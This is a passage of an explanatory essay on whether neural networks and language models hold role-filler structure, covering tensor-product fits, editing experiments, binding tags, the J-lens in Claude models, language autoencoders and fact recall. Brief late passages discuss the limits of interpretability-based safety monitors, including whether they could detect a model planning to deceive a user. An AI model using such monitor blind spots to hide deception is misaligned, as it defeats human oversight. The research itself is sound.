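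The two networks do behave differently when a unit fails. If the top left unit goes to zero in the pattern with explicit parts, unbinding the agent gives (0, 1) instead of (1, 1), but the vector for Mary doesn't change. In the other pattern, the same failure changes both vectors. The agent becomes (0.4, 1), and the patient becomes (−0.2, −1) instead of (1, −1). An experimenter who could damage a few units at a time could tell which kind of pattern a system uses.

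Response times could also provide evidence. Suppose a task requires taking a clause out of a sentence, exchanging its agent and patient, and putting it back. A serial machine, which performs one operation on explicit symbols at a time, takes longer with each added operation, whereas Smolensky's theorem allows a network to do the whole task in one step. If response times did not rise with the number of operations, this would count against the serial machine, but not against every Classical theory, because Fodor and Pylyshyn allow many symbolic processes to run at once.

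People's errors are harder to interpret because both views can predict them. Smolensky's view predicts that even a healthy system will depart from its symbolic description, and a Classicist can predict mistakes by adding noise to a store of explicit records, as ACT-R does.

In an artificial network, researchers can look for the parts directly. They could record the middle layer of Chalmers's second network as it turned "John loves Michael" into a passive, and check whether some of the layer's activity depended only on who did the loving. If so, they could replace that activity with the corresponding activity from "Helen loves Michael" and see whether the output became "Michael is loved by Helen".

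## Do trained networks form role-filler structure on their own?

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues looked for role-filler structure in networks that nobody had designed to represent roles, ranging from small networks that rearrange letters to seven large language models. In 1990, Smolensky had suggested that networks might someday learn tensor product patterns by themselves, but he thought the learning rules and simulators of the time were too weak.

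### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

The simplest case McCoy and colleagues studied is a network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder compresses the list into a single vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder writes the reversed list from that vector alone. All ten copies of this network reversed every unfamiliar list correctly, so the vector must contain both the letters and their positions. The researchers wanted to know how the vector represents this information.

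Their hypothesis was a tensor product followed by one more linear step:

vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is the vector for a letter, each r is the vector for its position, and ⊗ is the tensor product. The matrix W and the constant vector b let the equation fit a network that has the same structure in different coordinates, like the two patterns for "John loves Mary" in the previous section. A program adjusts the letter vectors, the position vectors, W and b until the equation's results are as close as possible to the network's own vectors. McCoy and colleagues then take new lists, replace the encoder's vector with the equation's, and count how often the decoder still outputs the whole reversed list correctly.

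Someone has to tell the program which role each letter has. When a letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in every copy. Counting only from the end worked nearly as well, which makes sense because the network has to write the last letter first. Counting only from the start worked poorly, as did giving every letter the same role.

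These failures show that the equation cannot fit every set of vectors. With positions counted from the start, the vector for Q M Z, minus the one for Q S, plus the one for V S, has to equal the one for V M Z, whatever numbers the program chooses. Having more roles doesn't guarantee a better fit either. On this kind of task, the 729 roles based on each letter's neighbours always did worse than the 21 roles based on counting from both ends.

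*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy and others, 2018) introduced the method for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. It found tensor product structure in networks trained to reproduce sequences, but concluded that the usual training tasks for sentence encoders might not reliably produce it. The 2026 work covers four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its start and end. Counting each item's position from both ends gave an average accuracy above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 97.3% in the other.

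The networks seem to represent order mainly when the task requires it. When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, an equation that ignored their order fit all four kinds of network at least reasonably well, though adding positions still improved the fit for most of them.

### Seven language models

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, because each layer produces one vector per token. McCoy and colleagues first studied the vector for the full stop, which could contain information about everything before it. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from this vector. The decoder was always right for simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet". It typically got every word right in more than 85% of word lists and more than half of the complex sentences.

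They then fed the decoder vectors computed from a fitted equation. With suitable roles, the decoder was again perfect on the simple sentences, and it did about as well on the lists as it had with the models' own vectors. For complex sentences, counting positions from both ends worked much better than using grammatical roles, so the full stop's vector seems to encode word order more than syntax.

On the complex sentences, the decoder often did better with the equation's vectors than with the real ones it had learned from. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, it scored 96% with the equation's vectors and 71% with the real ones. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the model realises a symbolic structure imperfectly and the equation realises it exactly. But the program computes the equation's vector from the words of the sentence, so the vector contains every word,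 including any that the model has partly lost. The higher score therefore shows that the decoder can read the equation's vectors, not that the model's vectors contain all the same information. McCoy and colleagues note that an equation can fit well and still contain information that the network lacks.

These tests also don't show whether the language models use the structure, since a separately trained decoder did the reading. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested GPT-OSS on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. In all 25 layers, they replaced the vectors for every token that varied from problem to problem, then let the model write its answer from the replacements. This took more than 3,000 GPU hours, so they did it for only one model.

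GPT-OSS itself scored 76% on the syllogisms, 94% on the passives and above 96% on the other four tasks. With the best set of roles, the replacements came within 2.36% of the model's score on every task, and the gap was largest in arithmetic. These roles were specific to each task, and each token's vector was modeled as holding that token and all the earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "helped" would include "spy" in the role "subject noun, as seen from the verb". Equations that put only one word in each vector did worse.

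### Moving "clever"

If the vectors really have parts, it should be possible to change one part without changing the rest. Suppose the input is "The clever doctor helped the lawyer". The fitted equation supplies one vector for "clever" describing the subject and another for "clever" describing the object. McCoy and colleagues subtract the first from the model's own vectors and add the second, at each token and layer where the equation implies that the adjective affects the vector. The prompt stays the same, but the model should now answer as if the input were "The doctor helped the clever lawyer".

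They tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, 100 times each, including these:

| Edit to the model's vectors | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replace one number in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective to another noun | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
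| Move a relative clause | 95.8% |

For instance, replacing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Most of the edits in the table scored above the 90.3% average for all 31 kinds, so some of the others must have scored noticeably lower.

McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the vector of the word being replaced or moved. Replacing a word generally still worked almost as well, but moving one worked much less well. A word's own vector therefore seems to hold most of the information about its identity, while other words' vectors also hold information about its place in the structure.

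An edit that appears to move an adjective from one noun to another might only change its numbered place in the sentence. To check this, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of sentences such as these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

Moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences. The moves differ grammatically because the librarian is the object of the verb in the first sentence and part of a phrase about the tutor in the second. If the edits only changed word order, the edit for one sentence should work on the other. With prepositional phrases like these, the matching edit worked at least 94% of the time and the wrong one at most 7%. With relative clauses, the wrong edit worked up to 61% of the time in one condition. The model's vectors evidently encode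 grammatical roles, but the equation does not always separate them cleanly from word order.

### Leaving combinations out of the fit

A network could pass the substitution test with an unrelated vector for every combination of word and role. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out of the fit. The program might be fitted on sentences with "scientist" as an object but never as a subject, then have to predict the vector for a sentence with "scientist" as the subject. The language model had already learned from its own training data, so the held-out combinations test how its vectors are organised, not whether it can understand new sentences.

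The prediction is possible if a role changes every word's vector in the same way. Suppose that, as objects, the doctor is (1, 0), the lawyer is (0, 1) and the scientist is (0.5, 0.5), halfway between them. As subjects, the doctor is (3, 1) and the lawyer is (1, 3). If the network uses one linear rule to bind every word to the subject role, the scientist as subject must also be halfway between them, at (2, 2). If every combination had its own unrelated vector, the scientist's subject vector could not be predicted from the other five.

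McCoy and colleagues checked this reasoning on a network they built with a random, unrelated vector for each letter in each position. The equation matched that network well when it had been fitted to every combination of letter and position, but failed completely on new combinations. High substitution accuracy alone is therefore not evidence that a network combines words and roles systematically.

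The predictions mostly succeeded for trained networks. McCoy and colleagues compared them with the best score possible if the new combinations were unpredictable. For example, with three letters left over and three empty places, a guess would be right one time in six. The predictions clearly beat this score for almost every small network and for the full stops in all seven language models, apart from some first layers. The exceptions were a transformer trained to take letters alternately from both ends, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

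These predictions depend on words sharing dimensions. If "doctor", "lawyer" and "scientist" each had its own dimension, "scientist" would not be halfway between other words. McCoy and colleagues therefore penalised the program for using more dimensions than it needed. In the trials they used to set it, the penalty raised accuracy on new combinations from 0 to between 86% and 90% for three language models. With two new combinations per example, GPT-OSS's accuracy was 100% on Python programs and the three rewriting tasks, 94% on syllogisms and 43% on arithmetic, where guessing would give 50%. Although substitution and most of the edits that McCoy and colleagues describe worked on arithmetic, there is therefore no good evidence that the model binds numbers to places by a general rule.

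### Concepts as added directions

Many researchers who study the insides of language models assume the linear representation hypothesis. In one version, each concept has its own vector, or direction, and a network represents several concepts by adding their vectors. This version has the binding problem described in the first section, because a sum doesn't preserve word order.

One can avoid the problem by giving "cats as subject" and "cats as object" separate directions. This is compatible with a tensor product representation, which is also a sum of such directions. The tensor product also requires both directions to come from the same vector for "cats", combined with different roles.

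In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) tested this idea on OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on Othello games. They treated the board's 64 squares as roles and the colours on them as fillers. Their decoder recovered the state of the board using one vector per square and one per colour, combined by the tensor product, instead of an independent direction for each square-colour pair.

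Zhang and McCoy argue that tensor products explain why several methods based on adding directions work. One is the analogy, in which a fixed difference between vectors corresponds to a fixed change in meaning. Replacing "linguist" with "actor" as the subject should change a sentence's vector in the same way whether the object is "chef" or "student", because the rest of the sentence cancels out when one vector is subtracted from the other. Another is activation patching, in which a researcher copies a vector from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another and sees how the answer changes. Zhang and McCoy instead constructed patches from a fitted equation, and in three language models the effects of these patches had correlations above 0.999 with the effects of real ones.

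These results fit the tensor product view, but they would also follow if "actor as subject" and "actor as object" had unrelated directions, because changing the subject would still add one fixed vector and subtract another. For the patching experiment, Zhang and McCoy represented each filler with 128 numbers, while their sentences used only 77 occupations and 5 verbs, so the equation could have fit every combination separately. Predicting missing combinations separates the two possibilities, and Zhang and McCoy also report such predictions in an exploratory experiment.

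### Matching entities by a shared tag

Prompts often describe several people or things of the same kind. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used prompts that place Alice in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, without naming either city. To say which city Bob lives in, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France. Feng and Steinhardt found that models do this with "binding IDs", vectors that work like tags. The model adds one tag to the vectors for Alice and France and another to those for Bob and Thailand, and answers the question by finding the country whose tag matches Bob's.

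They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many prompts. Adding this difference to the vector for France and subtracting it from the one for Thailand should swap the tags, so that the model places Alice in Thailand. In the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this swap reduced accuracy on the original facts from 99–100% to 0–3%. Swapping the people's tags instead had a similar effect. Swapping both sets restored the original pairs, and accuracy returned to 97–99%. Random vectors of the same kind had almost no effect.

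These tags bind by addition, which the first section showed is not enough to represent a sentence in one vector. If a model added the tagged vectors for Alice, France, Bob and Thailand, the sum would be the same whether Alice lived in France and Bob in Thailand or the reverse. A transformer can use addition because it keeps a separate vector for each token.

McCoy and colleagues' equation would fit these tagged vectors too. If every filler and role vector ends with an extra 1, their tensor product includes the original filler and role vectors, and the matrix W can add the two. A good fit to vectors that each hold only one element therefore does not show that the network multiplies fillers by roles. Evidence for multiplication has to come from vectors that hold several elements at once, such as those for full stops.

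Later work found that tags are only part of the explanation. Feng and Steinhardt had already found a question-answering task in which models used another mechanism. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated three mechanisms with pairs of prompts like these:

- "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

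They took the vector at the last token of the second prompt, from a layer just before the model retrieves the answer, and put it into the model's run on the first prompt. The model should then answer "jam" if the vector means "the second pair", "ale" if it means "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it points directly to "pie".

All three happened, and the mixture depended on where the item was. In lists of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. The positional signal was blurred there, and some answers came from neighbouring groups. The model compensated by using the other two signals. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three signals in a simple formula that predicted the probability of each possible answer. Its predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to one model's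 probabilities. A formula that used only position scored 0.44, lower than one that treated all answers as equally likely. The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

This complicates the idea that a language model fills a set of fixed roles. "Second pair" is a role in the usual sense, and we would roughly expect blurring between neighbours if nearby positions had overlapping role vectors. But "whatever goes with Ann" uses another filler as the role, like Smolensky's role "followed by *b*". A model may therefore store the same fact under more than one description and rely on different ones as the list grows.

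The answer also depends on which part of a model's vectors researchers examine. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) could read who did what to whom from the full residual stream of three models, but not from the part that current tools translate into words.

### Having a structure and fitting a description

McCoy and colleagues' edits and their predictions of missing combinations together give good reason to say that GPT-OSS has role-filler structure in its vectors when it rewrites sentences or works out what a short program does. The substitution results alone could mean only that role-filler structure describes the models well, as the network with random vectors shows. The edits are much harder to explain that way, because the researchers calculated in advance what to change and the model's answers changed accordingly.

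McCoy and colleagues describe the structure in trained networks, but not how it develops. They do not claim that the networks compute tensor products, and they leave open how later layers process the structure. They also cannot tell which kind of structured vector a network uses, because Plate's vectors and the other main designs are all special cases of their equation. They chose the roles themselves, up to 3,771 of them for the Python task, and a simple symbolic program could solve every task perfectly.

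The equation can also leave out much of what is in the vectors. In Zhang and McCoy's experiments with simple sentences, it accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the vectors of models designed to encode sentences, but for language models' vectors at the full stop, the figure was only known to be above 60%. The rest may include noise and information that these tasks never used.

Classicists can claim that networks that do well on symbolic tasks turned out to contain something like the structure Fodor and Pylyshyn said those tasks require. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument was about representations, whereas most later tests measure only behaviour. In their view, a network that behaved systematically without systematic representations would overcome Fodor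 and Pylyshyn's challenge, but McCoy and colleagues' results do not provide an example of one.

But the networks learned this structure from training, possibly because people who use symbols had produced much of the training data. Networks trained to sort letters made much less use of order. McCoy and colleagues' network with unrelated vectors also copied lists with more than 99% accuracy, so success at a task that seems to need general roles does not guarantee that a network has them. Networks that become systematic under some kinds of training are little help to a Classicist who wants to explain why all minds are systematic.

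The main claim that distributed theorists lose is that patterns in a trained network have no natural interpretation in terms of symbols. They can still say that the symbolic description is only approximate, as Smolensky did in 1988. McCoy and colleagues agree, and call their position limitivism, the view that networks approach symbol systems in the limit without fully becoming them. The 90.3% success rate of their edits, which they cite in support, is weak evidence because an edit can also fail if the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or estimated a vector imprecisely. Better evidence would be errors that can be predicted from a description of the units but not from the symbolic description.

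Structured-vector theorists can claim the most credit, since they proposed this form of representation decades before anyone could look for it in a language model. But the experiments only concern how a model represents text it is currently reading. A model can represent "the clever doctor" with separable parts while processing the sentence, and still store its information about doctors in weights that can't be separated in the same way.

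## How much of a model's internal structure can be read out in words?

McCoy and colleagues changed GPT-OSS's answers by editing the role-filler structure in its vectors, so the model must use that structure. But the structure may still not be generally accessible to the model, just as a person may be able to type a door code but not recite it.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for information that is generally accessible within Anthropic's Claude models. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that people become conscious of something when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences.

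### A direction for every word

Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap also used to interpret neurons. It measures how a small change in the residual stream affects the model's score for each possible word, both at that point in the text and later. Suppose that adding 0.1 to one number in the stream raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The effects per unit are 3 and 1, so the average is 2. The averages for all the numbers in the stream make up the lens vector for "spider" at that layer. Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand texts to calculate such a vector for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text and leaves a general tendency to make the model output "spider" at that point or later.

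One reads the model's state by taking its dot product with each lens vector and listing the words that score highest. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" scores high in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has numbers, so the lens vectors together could reproduce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only the part of a state that a few lens vectors can reproduce when added with positive weights, and call it the J-space. In the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors are typically active at a time, and the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's vectors. Much of the rest seems to concern syntax and bookkeeping. The J-space also has little room for unrelated things, and held only about six words at any one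 point when the model read a list of random words.

### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses "spider" to work out its answer by swapping the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in its state and changing nothing else. The answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. The answer that fitted the new concept became the model's first choice in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

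Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, so the model seems to use "ant" as an input when it works out the number of legs. This makes it less likely that the animal swap worked only because the vector for "ant" contains a little of "6".

General access also requires that different processes can use the same representation. Replacing the representation of France with that of China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the correct answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. The swaps failed mostly where the original concept had been weak in the J-space, and they worked least well for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space,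 or the lens vectors for numbers may not match the ones it uses.

A concept's representation also extends outside the J-space, so Gurnee and colleagues compared the parts inside and outside it. They estimated a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that imply the concept. The J-space part typically explained only 10–15% of this vector's variance, but swapping it for another concept's J-space part produced the answer that fits the new concept in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and this fell to 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

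### Information that the model uses but does not report

The same information can guide a model's writing by one route and its reports by another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read a question about the passage. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. The other seven passages they tested gave similar results.

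In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. Swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear in the J-space. The model answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65.

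When the model is only breaking lines, the count is therefore like the door code. But unlike the person at the door, the model can bring the number into the J-space to answer a question that requires it. Whether information is accessible thus depends partly on the model's task.

### Who treated whom

All these swaps replace one concept with another, and none exchanges the roles of two concepts. The lens produces a ranked list of words, so it may show "doctor", "lawyer" and "treat" without showing who treated whom. This is the binding problem again, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, identifies intermediate concepts more reliably, but it also gives each word one fixed direction per layer.

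Roles might still be in the J-space in a form that the list doesn't show. Dawlah and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, using 2,400 sentences for each model in groups of four. For one group, they report how likely the model was to answer "doctor" to the question "Who treated someone?":

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Probability of "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent | 99.4% |
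| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent | 99.5% |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient | 26.7% |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | patient | 8.5% |

The doctor comes first in one sentence of each kind, so word order alone does not reveal the role.

The researchers then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, to predict whether a chosen person was the agent in a sentence from the model's state at the end of it. They gave the probe the full residual stream, the J-space part (a combination of 16 lens vectors), or the remainder of the stream without that part. A small part of the stream may hold less information just because of its size, so they also tested a random 16-dimensional subspace for comparison. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

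| Part of the state | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Stream without the J-space part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The J-space did worse than the random subspace in all three models, but in the two Gemma models the difference was only 1.6 points. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the random subspace was the same for every sentence while the program chose new lens vectors for each one. The second row is stronger evidence, because removing the J-space part barely reduced the probe's performance. The J-space still did worse than the random subspace when more flexible probes were used.

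The figures in the table are for probes trained and tested on the same pair of people. When the researchers tested a probe on a pair it was not trained on, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to about 28%, even with the full stream. This drop is not good evidence against general roles, because the right answer depended on which person the researchers had chosen to ask about, and nothing in "The driver thanked the passenger" shows that they had chosen the driver.

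At the chosen person's own word, the probe's task is the same for every pair, and its accuracy on new pairs was 59–64% with the full stream and 51–52% with the J-space. These numbers are low partly because a transformer processes text from left to right. At "The doctor", it has not yet processed "treated" or "was treated", so no probe could be right more than about 75% of the time on sentences like those in the first table.

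### Changing and removing parts of the state

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by adding a vector to the model's state. They looked for the direction that most increased the model's preference for naming a particular person as the agent. In Gemma-3-12B, adding a vector in this direction multiplied the odds of that answer by about 2.6, and adding one in the opposite direction divided them by about 2.7. They conclude that the model has directions that affect what it reports about roles but not how it assigns them.

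The first half of that conclusion seems too generous, because a direction chosen because it makes the model answer "doctor" would do so even if it had nothing to do with roles. If the direction changed who had which role, its effect should depend on the doctor's role in the sentence. The researchers found no more of this dependence than when they used the direction for someone not in the sentence.

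The second half depends on a weak test. To check their editing method, the researchers swapped one person for another, but this barely changed the answers of any of the three models. They edited one token at one layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues made their swaps at every token and over many layers, which may explain the different results. The researchers also fitted their directions to the whole residual stream, so the result provides little evidence about the J-space in particular.

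The last experiment removed the ten most active lens directions from the model's state. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing them at the word for the person reduced accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The model still matched a description of a profession to the correct person in 92% of cases, so the drop was not simply a failure to identify the two people. Three versions of the lens gave similar results. Qwen's accuracy fell only from 79.0% to 76.8%. Gemma-3-12B's fell from 88.3% to 73.6%, but it also became worse at identifying the people, so its drop was not clearly due to damaged binding. Removing the directions at the end of the sentence had no such effect in any of the models.

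Gemma-3-27B-IT is the only one of the three models trained to follow instructions. It is also larger than the other Gemma model and about the same size as Qwen. The result shows that this model needs something in the J-space to assign roles, but it doesn't show that the roles themselves are there. In "The doctor treated the lawyer", the researchers removed the directions at "doctor", before the model had processed the words that make the doctor the agent, so any damage in such sentences must come from losing something that later steps need.

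The models can still report the roles, since they answered between 79% and 99% of the questions about them correctly before any editing. The lens, applied at the end of a sentence, therefore misses some of what the model can put into words. The question came after the sentence, so the model may bring the answer into the J-space only once it has read the question, as it does with line lengths. Putting the question first would help to test this. For now, a safety monitor that read only the list of active words might not be able to tell whether the model plans to deceive a user or a user plans to deceive the model.

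### Decoders that supply a form

Other methods produce whole relations instead of lists of words. Dawlah and colleagues name propositional probes, which Feng, Russell and Steinhardt introduced in 2025, as the closest earlier work to their own. These probes build on the binding tags that Feng and Steinhardt found. Suppose a text says that Ann is a nurse and Bob is a pilot. One set of probes identifies the names and jobs, and a comparison within a "binding subspace" of the residual stream then matches each name to a job. The output is a list of propositions, such as "Ann works as a nurse".

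Researchers can check the propositions a probe produces against the text, but they supply the form of those propositions themselves, because they decide in advance that people have jobs and which jobs are possible. The probe would assign Ann a job even if the model had not connected her with one. But the form is the same whether Ann is the nurse or the pilot, so if the output changes correctly when Ann and another person swap jobs in the text, the pairing must come from the model's state. This is good evidence that the state contains the relation, but it doesn't show that all of the model's own processes can use it.

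Natural language autoencoders describe a model's internal vectors in ordinary text, without needing a fixed list of propositions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single vector from the original model and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recreate the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, and the trained pairs recover 60–80% of the variance in the original vectors.

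This check is a poor test of whether a description gets the roles right. If swapping the doctor and the lawyer changes only 2% of the variance in a vector, a description with the roles reversed could score almost as well as the correct one. A small share of the variance can still matter a great deal, as the J-space experiments show.

The verbalizer may also describe structure that isn't in the vector, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn. It writes in sentences, which normally have to specify who did what. If a vector contained only "nurse", "patient" and "treat", a language model would probably write that the nurse treated the patient, because that is what usually happens. The verbalizer also begins training on summaries written by another model, so it learns to write plausible descriptions before it is rewarded for accuracy.

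The verbalizer's descriptions contain many false claims. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and who did what to whom is usually a detail. Removing a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

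A better check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's state. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. In another test, they changed a description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and the model chose odd numbers more often.

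Both edits replace one concept with another, so a set of concepts without roles could explain the results. One could test for roles by swapping the doctor and the lawyer in a description and checking whether the model changes its answer about who treated whom. Dawlah and colleagues suggest comparing their results with what these autoencoders recover from Gemma-3-27B-IT.

Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless moved towards tools that turn internal states into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team is putting less effort into a complete account of how networks work, which has proved difficult, and more into research with near-term uses in safety. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The tools work well enough for Anthropic to build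 monitors on them, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A monitor can be useful if it picks up the right themes and prompts someone to investigate, even when its sentences get the relations wrong.

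## Can facts stored in weights be retrieved, reversed and removed?

The methods in the last section are used to read what a model is processing at one moment, but most of what a model has learned about the world is stored in its weights and appears in its activations only when a cue retrieves it. A database user can find a record from any of its fields, read it in either direction, change or delete it, and find out if no such record exists. Researchers have tried each of these operations on language models.

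### Feed-forward layers as memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gives the standard account of where a transformer keeps long-term knowledge. A feed-forward layer is another name for an MLP block. Each of its neurons has a key k, made up of its incoming weights, and a value v, made up of its outgoing weights. For an input x, the layer's output is

f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + …,

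where f is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Without f, this is the matrix memory of the first section. If the keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the input (1, 0) returns the first value plus 0.6 times the second. But neurons usually have a bias, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes in the formula. With a bias of −0.6, the two activations become 0.4 and 0, so the layer returns only 0.4 times the first value. The layer can therefore suppress weak matches, much as softmax does in attention. But a model discards attention's keys and values when it finishes with a text and keeps its feed-forward weights, as *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) explains.

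Shone and Dunlap found that a fact usually depends on many neurons. Researchers who edit facts therefore tend to treat the whole layer's activations as the cue and its outgoing weight matrix as the memory. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a simple matrix of this kind, a sum of outer products that maps each word to the words likely to follow it. Recall works because the words' vectors are nearly at right angles to each other.

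### Retrieval from a new cue

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences in a fixed order, giving the person's date of birth, city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. The models learned to recite the biographies almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on questions about half of the people, such as who employed each person, and tested the models on the other half. The models answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. They did best on dates of birth, at 33%, because the date always came straight after the name.

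Accuracy rose to 96.6% when the models were trained on five versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict the employer from a model's internal state at several points in the biography. For the model trained on one version, the classifiers did little better than guessing until just before the employer's name. That model had stored the employer but had learned to produce it after all the preceding text, so the person's name was not enough of a cue. For the model trained on five shuffled versions, the classifiers were almost always right as soon as the person's name had appeared.

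Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested much larger models for the same problem, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model might know where Oasis played their first gig but be unable to say which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning first.

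Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed pages and could directly recall 84.6% of those it had encoded. For the least viewed pages, it encoded 94.5% of facts and could directly recall 63.3% of those.

These figures may exaggerate how much the models have stored but cannot use. The passages are about 100 words long, so a model might sometimes guess the missing item, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable ones. Encoding is also easier to demonstrate than knowledge, because a model has to pass only one of two tests to count as encoding a fact but must answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing it. Still, these problems don't easily explain the difference of around 20 points between popular and obscure facts, because the same standards applied to both.

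When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they recalled all but 11–12% of the facts. This is surprising because the questions do not require several steps of reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons for a similar improvement in Gemini-2.5-Flash. One is extra computation. When they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a set of hard factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning.

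The other reason is that the model recalls related facts as it reasons. It gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. When Gekhman and colleagues gave it facts from its own reasoning about the earlier kings, it named the tenth correctly, but meaningless text of the same length didn't help. An associative memory should behave like this, because a fuller cue overlaps more with what is stored, and the model's reasoning supplies that fuller cue.

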